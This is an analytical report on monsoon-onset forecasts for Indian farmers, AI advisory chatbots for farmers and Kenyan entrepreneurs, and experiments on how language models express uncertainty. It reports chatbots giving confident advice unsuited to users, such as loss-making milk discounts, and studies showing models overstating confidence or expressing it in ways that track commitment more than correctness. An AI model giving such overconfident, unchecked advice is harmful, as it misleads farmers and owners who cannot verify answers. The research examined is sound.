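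If the figure held for all 38 million farmers, between 12 and 20 million would have changed their plans, but there are reasons to expect fewer. The callers worked for the government that had sent the forecasts, so some farmers may have given the answer they thought the callers wanted. Farmers who answered the call may also have been more likely to read the ministry's texts. Most importantly, the surveys had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway, as many untrained farmers in Malawi did.

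The call-centre result is still evidence that many farmers noticed the messages, which was not guaranteed. The Innovation Commission describes an earlier trial in the state of Maharashtra in which farmers got up to a hundred texts a month with weather, prices and farming advice, and did nothing differently.

The economist Michael Kremer, who co-wrote the paper by Aitken and colleagues and co-founded PxD, has estimated that the programme probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent. The programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, so recipients would have to gain about $2.70 each on average. If only 31% of them changed anything, those farmers would have to gain about $8.70 each. The estimate is plausible because trials of other forecasts have found gains in that range, but it is a projection from those trials, not a measurement of this programme.

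### The comparison in Odisha

Odisha offers a better test because the government chose at random which blocks (subdivisions of a district) would get forecasts by phone. The state's phone system could not call everyone, so farmers in 57 blocks got recorded forecasts by phone between 22 May and 16 June 2025, while farmers in the other blocks got only the ministry's texts. The number of other blocks is 61 in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* and 60 in Harigaya's (2025) *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, which gives the total as both 117 and 118, but a difference of one block hardly matters to the result.

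From August 2025, researchers surveyed 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the others. They asked whether farmers remembered the forecast, what they had planted and when, and how well they understood probabilities. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their trials, the researchers later planned to call the same farmers again in February 2026 about harvests, spending and migration, and changed the end date to 30 June 2026.

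PxD lists the experiment as completed, but its entry still had no results in July 2026. The trial had therefore not yet shown how many farmers remembered the forecast or how many understood it, the figures most needed to test whether it changed their decisions.

Both groups were sent texts, so the results, when they appear, will show what a voice call adds rather than whether the forecasts helped overall. If the groups turn out alike, the texts may have been enough, or neither texts nor calls may have had any effect. With about 1,000 farmers in each group, the survey can reliably detect a gap of roughly six to eight percentage points in the share who changed a plan, assuming that farmers in the same block give somewhat similar answers. If 60% of farmers answered the calls, about the rate in Karnataka, the calls would have to change the plans of 10–14% of those who answered for the trial to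 be likely to detect an effect.

Harigaya registered the trial in October 2025, after the first survey had begun. The registered list of outcomes therefore protects less than usual against choosing the most favourable results afterwards, but the late registration does not affect the random choice of blocks.

### The 2026 season

AgriTimes reported that the government planned to have its own institutes make the 2026 forecasts. Evidence Action describes an AI model built by IMD and two other government bodies, which gives the odds of monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states. Telangana, which was not among the 13 states in 2025, arranged to send the forecasts to farmers over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and pictures. Because this model is different from the one used in 2025, the tests that Aitken and colleagues published don't show how well calibrated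 it is. A forecast for a sub-district is also not necessarily more accurate than one for a square 200 km across.

Most public attention went to the older forecast for Kerala. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, report that on 15 May IMD forecast that the monsoon would arrive by 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date. Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) puts the actual arrival about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin of error, which means around 4 June. The newspaper reported in its headline that IMD had missed the mark, and described fresh concern among farmers preparing to sow.

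The seriousness of this miss depends on how often the margin was supposed to hold. If outcomes follow a bell curve and fall within four days about two-thirds of the time, an error of nine days or more should happen about once in 40 years. If the margin was supposed to hold 95% of the time, such an error should almost never happen. Farmers can't tell which case applies when a forecast gives a margin of error without a probability.

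IMD also expected a weak season because of El Niño. *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that by early June IMD had lowered its rainfall forecast from 92% to 90% of the long-term average and put the chance of a deficient season at 60%. El Niño alone would not justify a 60% chance. A minister told parliament in August that El Niño had affected monsoon rainfall in seven of the 16 El Niño years since 1950, according to *IMD El Nino Forecast Aids Monsoon Preparedness* (2026).

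*June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall* (Sharma, 2026) reports that India received 99.5 mm of rain in June, 40% below normal and the lowest total for that month since 2014. India usually gets about 870 mm between June and September, so June's shortfall alone was nearly 8% of the normal seasonal total. The season would end at 90% of average if rainfall in the other three months was only about 3% below normal. June's shortfall therefore made the forecast look likely to come true, though forecasters expected rainfall to recover in July.

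The agriculture ministry responded to the outlook by updating contingency plans, some of them a decade old, for the 150 to 200 districts most at risk (Shagun, 2026, *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*). Saha and colleagues report that the late and erratic rain gave small farmers who lack irrigation less time to sow pulses, oilseeds and coarse grains. They also criticise the weakness of local advice, which onset forecasts are meant to improve.

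The forecast error in Kerala was little reason to trust the local forecasts less. The Kerala forecast used a different method and was for a date that is almost no use for predicting the rain elsewhere. But IMD's name is on both, so a farmer who does not know the difference may lose confidence in the local forecast before she can see how it performs where she lives.

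## Chatbots that advise farmers and small businesses

The monsoon messages of 2025 gave farmers the odds of rain, but farmers could not ask what those odds meant for their own fields. They can ask chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These chatbots usually reply with fluent, personal advice without giving odds, and a farmer who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

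### From a spoken question to an answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its example is an imagined bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones one of the services when the rains are late and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. Speech recognition turns her question into text, and a translation model puts it into English.
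2. The software classifies it as a question about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast.
3. A language model finds planting advice in a library of farming documents and writes an answer that fits the forecast.
4. The software translates the answer into Swahili and turns it into speech, which she hears five to eight seconds after asking.

The forecast's probability never reaches the answer in this sequence. The service also doesn't ask what her seed costs or whether she could afford to replant, although being able to ask such questions is the main advantage a conversation has over a text message. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that combines forecasts with readings from soil sensors. One message told a cotton grower that the forecast showed no rain for five days, "so you must water by tomorrow evening". A grower who pays a lot for water might prefer to know the chance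 of rain and decide for herself.

The sequence has about eight operations, counting each translation and lookup, and any of them can introduce a mistake. If each were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right 78% of the time. The farmer hears only the final recording, so she cannot tell whether the service misheard her or the forecast was wrong.

She will not learn much from her harvest either. Suppose crops fail three times in ten after good advice and five times in ten after bad advice, because pests and drought ruin some crops whatever the farmer does. If she starts with 50% confidence in the chatbot, five good harvests in a row should raise it only to 84%. With the forecaster in the first section, who was either right 70% of the time or guessing, five correct forecasts would have raised the same starting confidence to 98%.

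### Who uses them

Krishna (2026), in *From agents to algorithms*, counts more than 60 AI advisory tools for farmers in use or on trial in India and sub-Saharan Africa. Krishna puts the cost at about $0.30 per farmer, compared with $30 for conventional extension.

FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, has answered over 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. In India, governments run several of the largest services. Farmers asked Kisan e-Mitra more than 8.2 million questions about benefit payments, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* Answers to those questions are easier to check than farming advice because farmers can see whether a payment has arrived. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR, which covers pests, prices and weather, had over three million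 downloads by August 2026.

The national government also has a voice assistant, Bharati, on its Bharat-VISTAAR platform. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) describes Bharati as a phone service. In November, the news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that Telangana would offer farmers AI advice in Telugu.

These figures are counts of downloads and questions, and the World Bank gives no error rates for either Indian service. MahaVISTAAR shows farmers where its information comes from. That helps farmers who can check the source, but the chatbot may still summarise a reputable source incorrectly, or the advice may not suit their fields.

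### How evaluators count errors

One of the more detailed tests comes from Digital Green. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) collected 11,966 questions and had agricultural experts in Bihar correct the answers. They split each corrected answer into about nine single facts, such as a fertiliser dose and the day to apply it. A language model then compared the facts in each new answer with those in the experts' version.

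The table shows the results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, before and after extra training on the experts' facts. The last row comes from a separate set of 200 pesticide questions, on which Singh and colleagues compared models with and without extra training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' facts that the answer included | 26% | 50% |
| Facts in the answer that matched the experts' | 64% | 53% |
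| Contradictions of the experts on pesticides | 3.2% | 1.4% |

The 47% of facts that matched nothing in the experts' answers may still be correct, so contradictions are a better measure of danger. There were about six contradictions before training and three after, a difference that could easily be chance. Doses more than double the recommended amount occurred at most twice in any version. Even so, if 1.4% of answers contradict the experts, a farmer who asks ten pesticide questions has a 13% chance of getting at least one such answer.

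Singh and colleagues accept the drop in matching facts because they consider omitting a safety precaution more dangerous than including a slight inaccuracy. But that depends on which fact is missing or wrong, since an invented dose could do more harm than a missing tip about spacing.

The test also shows that fluency is a poor guide to an answer's content. Before training, GPT-4o Mini scored 3.98 out of 5 for conversational quality but left out about three-quarters of what the experts considered relevant. The training favoured precise values over hedged ranges, which is sensible for a fertiliser dose but not for a date that depends on rain. Accuracy was lowest for harvest timing, which depends on the weather, the variety and the market.

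These results come from laboratory tests of older models. The live FarmerChat instead looks up documents, as in the bean farmer's example, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI pest-control adviser in Ghana on 1,240 simulated cases. Li and colleagues checked its answers against pesticide rules, such as whether a chemical is registered for the crop. The best version followed every rule in 94% of cases, so about 74 answers broke at least one. An AI judge scored the answers, after Li and colleagues had checked that it mostly agreed with human experts. Farmers' own questions are probably less clear than simulated ones, so the failure rate in use may be higher.

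### What farmers say they do with the advice

Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports a 2025 survey by the research firm 60 Decibels in which 70% of farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. FarmerChat was the first source of digital farming advice for 73% of users.

The same firm surveyed over 800 users of the five services that Collis and colleagues describe. Users were more willing to recommend these services than farmers usually are to recommend digital services. A third found the information hard to understand, and this was more common among less educated users. The share would probably be larger among small farmers generally, because far fewer of them have any higher education than the 30% of those surveyed who did.

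These surveys show that many users act on the advice, but not whether they are right to. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in early testing of FarmerChat, trust increased when the advice agreed with farmers' own experience and with advice they already had. Comparing answers in this way is a reasonable check on an unfamiliar adviser, but it will not catch an error the farmer already believes, and it may lead her to reject the answers that would have taught her most.

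Surveys of users also miss people who never adopted the service. Ng’ang’a and Grossi (2025) found low trust in AI advice among Kenyan farmers, many of whom preferred extension officers and local radio.

Randomised trials should give better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, a trial in 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru County, will measure whether access to FarmerChat changes farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income.

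*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a plan to give a fertiliser chatbot to 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. In a quarter of the villages, the chatbot recommends one fertiliser package and gives a single estimate of the return. In the others, it also explains how much the return could vary with harvests and prices. Some of those villages also get a video about risk, and others play an investment game with real payoffs. Because every household gets some version of the chatbot, the trial can show what information about risk adds, but not whether having the chatbot is better than having none. The trial runs until the end of 2027.

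### The trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs

The best published field evidence on open-ended AI advice comes from small businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook ads. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been to college.

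In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then a leading model. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got links to ordinary business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial with those above it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), the published version, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker half, up from 8% in the 2024 draft, and a gain of over 15% for the stronger half. As with the Telangana forecast, these opposite effects largely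 cancelled out in the average.

The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After a correction for multiple tests, the loss and the gap between the groups remained statistically significant (p = 0.02 for both), but the gain did not (p = 0.09), according to the online appendix by Otis, Clarke and colleagues.

Weaker owners did not seem to use the adviser less or ask it worse questions. The figures below come from the 2024 draft.

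| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 88% | 84% |
| Messages sent, on average | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Suggestions received, on average | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Increase in owners who credited or mentioned the adviser when describing changes | 1.8 points | 10.8 points |

Otis and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from the questions which half an owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the adviser's answers.

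Weaker and stronger owners made different changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often described changes particular to their business. An internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash introduced a detergent that customers wanted. Otis and colleagues conclude that both groups received similar advice but stronger owners were better at choosing from it.

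This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the loss. The researchers analysed the owners' descriptions after seeing the results, and they did not measure whether individual discounts lost businesses money. Two months is a short time for a price cut or an advertisement to bring in customers, so some of the measured loss may have been temporary.

The researchers had warned users that the adviser could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow. The warning did not prevent the losses, and because everyone with access received it, the trial cannot show whether it helped. The researchers also give conflicting figures on how experienced the users were with AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says 80% had never used generative AI, but the researchers' appendix lists 36% as using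 ChatGPT at least weekly.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one might give better advice or ask more about the business before advising. A new trial would have to test whether weaker owners would then benefit.

### Wrong advice, unsuited advice or a poor choice

Chatbot users can be harmed because the advice is wrong, because it is generally sound but doesn't suit them, or because they choose badly among sound suggestions. Better facts would fix wrong advice, but to fix unsuitable advice, the service must learn more about the user. Users who choose badly need help comparing their options.

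The tests in Bihar and Ghana show that some chatbot advice is wrong. But neither test tracked what happened on farms after a wrong answer, so nobody knows how much harm such answers do.

There is more evidence that advice often does not suit the farmers who receive it. In Collis and colleagues' survey, half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs. These farmers could not have followed the advice, so they were not underrelying on the chatbot. *Asking the right question* (Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI farming tools often ignore the circumstances of small farmers, especially women, because they rely on generic data. Krishna also finds that accuracy for particular sites remains weak. Farmers who cannot follow a recommendation do not lose money on it, though, so the survey mostly shows missed opportunities.

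A conversation in the appendix to the Kenyan business trial suggests that the advice was part of the problem, although the trial is usually taken as evidence of poor choices. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser had been instructed to learn about the business before making suggestions, but it immediately proposed discounts for bulk purchases, such as a free litre with every ten, and later "buy one get one free".

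If the seller pays 50 shillings a litre and charges 60, selling ten litres makes a profit of 100 shillings, and giving away an eleventh cuts that to 50. With "buy one get one free", the seller loses 40 shillings on every pair. A business with high margins might profit from either offer, but the adviser had not asked what the milk cost.

Otis and colleagues' diagram of their explanation also shows some suggestions that would reduce profits and others that would raise them, so some of the suggestions the weaker owners chose from were unsound. Lack of money may also have limited some owners' choices, since an owner can cut prices without any savings but has to pay up front for new gaming accessories. The trial best supports an explanation that combines unsuitable advice with owners who lacked the judgement, or perhaps the money, to pick something better.

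To separate these causes, researchers could ask local business experts to rate how well each suggestion suited the owner who received it, without knowing what the owner did. If weaker owners passed over good suggestions they could afford, poor choice would be the main cause. Researchers could also give some randomly chosen owners only the one or two suggestions the experts rated highest. If the losses disappeared, a shorter list would be a practical remedy.

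### When an extension agent checks the answer

An extension officer who knows the farm could catch advice that is wrong or doesn't suit that farm. In the Ghanaian system, the chatbot drafts an answer, and a local extension officer approves or edits it before the farmer sees it. Li and colleagues surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers and report that the officers' checks raised farmers' trust.

Whether the advice deserves that extra trust depends on how many errors officers catch. Li and colleagues measure how often and how heavily officers edit the drafts, but these measures don't include the errors that officers approve. The system also reuses approved answers for similar cases, as it did for about 60% of the simulated questions. This saves time but can repeat an officer's mistake.

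Krishna interviewed 82 people in India, Sri Lanka, Kenya and Malawi, and reports that extension officers certify AI advice they cannot verify. Krishna also found that farmers value AI most when an agent or a local businesswoman acts as an intermediary between them and the chatbot. These findings suggest that agents sometimes make the chatbot's advice seem more authoritative without doing much to check it, though interviews cannot show how often this happens.

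Having an agent check a chatbot's answers can lead farmers to follow more bad advice if she misses too many errors. Suppose six of every 100 answers are bad, and farmers act on 60% of answers that come straight from the chatbot but 90% of those an agent has approved. Without an agent, they act on 3.6 bad answers per 100. If the agent catches half of the bad ones, they act on 2.7, but if she catches only a quarter, they act on about four. She has to catch at least a third to avoid increasing the number of bad answers that farmers follow. With either agent, farmers also act on about 85 good answers instead of 56, so even a careless agent could do more good than harm if the bad answers are not too harmful.

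Extension agents are probably best at catching errors they can check against a reference. The experts who reviewed answers for Digital Green agreed with one another over 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on advice that depended on local conditions. An extension agent can compare a dose with the label, but may be no better than the chatbot at predicting whether the rain will last.

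Two new trials involve such intermediaries. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes an ongoing trial of FarmerChat with farmers and extension agents in 317 villages. Its main outcomes include farmers' confidence in their decisions, but greater confidence is an improvement only if the advice is good. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that provides AI tools to farmers and to the village entrepreneurs who serve them. It is due to end in January 2027. Either trial could measure how well intermediaries check the advice by giving them practice answers with known errors and counting how many they approve.

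## Experiments on how AI systems express uncertainty

In the Kenyan business trial, the researchers warned every user that the AI adviser could be wrong, and the weaker owners lost money anyway. A more useful chatbot would express doubt mainly about the answers most likely to be wrong. Experiments show that people respond to such doubts, but the doubts current AI systems express are often a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

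### From the model's probability to the user's decision

Suppose a farmer describes the spots on her bean leaves to a chatbot, which answers that the cause is a fungus. For descriptions like hers, that answer is right 60% of the time. Otherwise the cause is a virus that no spray can treat. The spray is worth its price only if the chance of a fungus is above 70%, so she should find out more before buying it. An expression of doubt will help her only if four conditions hold:

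1. The model's internal probability matches its accuracy. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these figures to work out how strongly it favours an answer. The condition fails if the model gives "fungus" a probability of 95%.
2. The wording matches the internal probability. This fails if the probability is 60% but the reply is "This is a fungal disease. Spray tomorrow."
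3. The reader understands the wording. This fails if the reply is "This is probably a fungus" and she takes that as near certainty.
4. The reader acts on what she has understood. This fails if she realises that the answer may well be wrong but buys the spray anyway, perhaps because she has nobody else to ask.

As with forecasts, a model can be well calibrated and still give every answer the same probability, which doesn't help the farmer choose which ones to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

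### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and not confident enough on easy science questions.

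One set of questions resembled a forecast, because the outcome was a matter of chance. Each model had to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and state the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the average stated chance was 34%, but the true chance, based on American life tables, was about 10%. Overall, confidence matched accuracy much more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right, while ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a 52.8% chance of being right.

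Models differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. A guesser who always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

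A model can also get a better Brier score simply by being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must also have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

Within each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters for farming services, which have good reason to use small, cheap models. Digital Green's tests in Bihar, for example, used GPT-4o Mini.

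Even a very capable model can greatly overestimate what it can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems from a branch of mathematics, choosing those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave the 87 problems that proved suitable an average chance of 61.7%, but solved nine (10.3%). The method exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because a list chosen this way will include many problems that the model overrates and none that it underrates.

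The ratings still gave some indication of which problems the model would solve. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, but only five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.71, a rough estimate because the model solved only nine problems. A mathematician could have used the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

### Where the confidence goes wrong

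Some of the error in a model's stated confidence arises when the model puts its internal probability into words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared internal probabilities with stated confidence in four models. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. The AUC for stated confidence was between 0.51 and 0.68.

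Kumaran then gave each model its earlier answer and a choice between passing it to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. A farming service that runs its own model could therefore do better by using the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence, but many commercial models do not provide them.

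Models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user, but up to 60% when it was their own.

Training can encourage false confidence. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training favours guessing. Grading the model's stated confidence by the Brier score removes this incentive, because false certainty makes the score worse.

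Training on user approval can have a similar effect. Developers show people several answers to the same question and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that this preference makes models' explanations too convincing. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) cite a similar preference for answers that sound certain in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Someone comparing two diagnoses of a bean disease often cannot tell which is right, so they can easily choose a confident wrong answer. According to research that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite, this training may also make the model's internal probabilities less reliable.

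Another possible explanation, offered by Steyvers and colleagues, is that a model writes its answer first and then continues with text that fits the answer, which tends to be an argument for it. Neither explanation is proven, and both could be true.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A farmer afraid of losing her crop might therefore hear less about the odds than a student who asked the same question out of curiosity.

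### What readers take from the words

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. In two experiments with 301 American participants, people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, so most of the information about which answers to doubt did not reach the participants.

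In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants became more confident as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure", so they understood the phrases. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for a sentence giving only the answer and the level of confidence.

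Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, participants were better at judging the model's accuracy, and so at telling which answers to doubt. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because they did not know enough to find better ones. Across the multiple-choice tests, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

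Phrases that look similar can have very different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", but 84% relied on one that began "I'm pretty confident it's". When the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% relied on it.

The effect of hedging also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual people hard geography questions and let them either rely on an AI system's answer or look it up. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but readers tended to discount the hedges, which cancelled out the benefit.

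The study covered English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, so it does not show how strong a hedge sounds in Swahili or Hindi. A service that writes its answers in English and then translates them, as the one for bean farmers in Kenya does, could easily make a hedge stronger or weaker. Leaving the hedge out also affects reliance, since Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers that expressed certainty.

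### Whether hedges lead to better decisions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for only four of the questions. For some of these participants, half of the AI answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

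| | No AI answers | AI answers, no hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges clearly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, although their ratings of its ability and honesty hardly changed.

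The randomly placed hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they seem to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, when the AI answer had a hedge, participants drew on their own internet search for 34% of their answers, compared with 23% when it did not. Checking was worthwhile because the AI was wrong half the time and participants could reach a better source with one click.

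The hedges also seem to have made people warier of unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33% of the time. People in the first-person group did so 52% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 44% when it was not. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%, but a general one lowered it from 95% to 83%. Kim and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results.

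Model-generated confidence scores did less well in a similar test. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave medical questions to 192 Americans with university degrees. The AI was again right half the time, and they showed its uncertainty in one of three ways.

| How the page showed uncertainty | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gave the right answer |
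|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people clearly better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Shading made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. People who saw a score for each step checked less, opening links for 32% of questions instead of 56%. These results may be due more to the scores than to the displays, since the scores came from GPT-4o Mini and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not choose answers for which the scores were accurate.

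Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's prediction and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was as accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by always following it, so their main problem was relying on it too little. Hedging every answer would probably have made them rely on it even less.

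### Less reliance or better-targeted reliance

A fall in agreement with an AI's advice is an improvement only if people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting too many of the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and farmers follow every unhedged answer and half of the hedged ones.

| Where the chatbot hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
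|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| On every answer | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| On 30 answers at random | 68 | 17 | 80% |
| On 30 answers, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones | 71 | 14 | 84% |

Hedging on every answer halves the number of both wrong and right answers that farmers follow. Researchers who measured only agreement would see a large drop in reliance and might count it as a success. In each of the last two rows, farmers follow 85 answers out of 100, but with selective hedges they follow three fewer wrong answers and three more right ones. The improvement is modest because the example assumes that the model's confidence has an AUC of about 0.75, which is realistic for a model's internal probabilities.

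Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a farmer gains 10 by following a right answer, and ignoring any answer gains or loses her nothing. Compared with no hedges, the selective hedges lead her to ignore nine more right answers, which would have gained her 90, and six more wrong ones. They are worth having if following a wrong answer costs her more than 15. Hedging on every answer leads her to ignore 40 more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs her more than 40. But if wrong answers are that costly, she loses money on average by following the chatbot and would do best to ignore it completely.

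The calculation does not account for the farmer's ability to check answers. If she can easily ask an extension agent about each hedged answer, even poorly placed hedges can help, as they did for Kim and colleagues' participants. But if the agent can answer only a few questions a week, hedges on every answer would not help the farmer choose which ones to ask about.

People can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident model. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants judge whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. After each of 50 judgements, participants learned whether they had been correct. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a system whose scores were not inflated.

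Participants found it much harder to learn to use the confidence scores when the researchers reversed them so that high confidence meant the system was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never learned to use the scores well. A model that is right more often when it is more confident can therefore be useful even if its percentages are too high, provided users quickly find out which answers were wrong.

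### What short quizzes cannot show about livelihoods

Li and Steyvers' participants got 50 results in about nine minutes, whereas farmers learn the results of advice far more slowly, if at all. These experiments show that people can learn to interpret an AI system's confidence, but they don't show that farmers will get enough feedback to do so.

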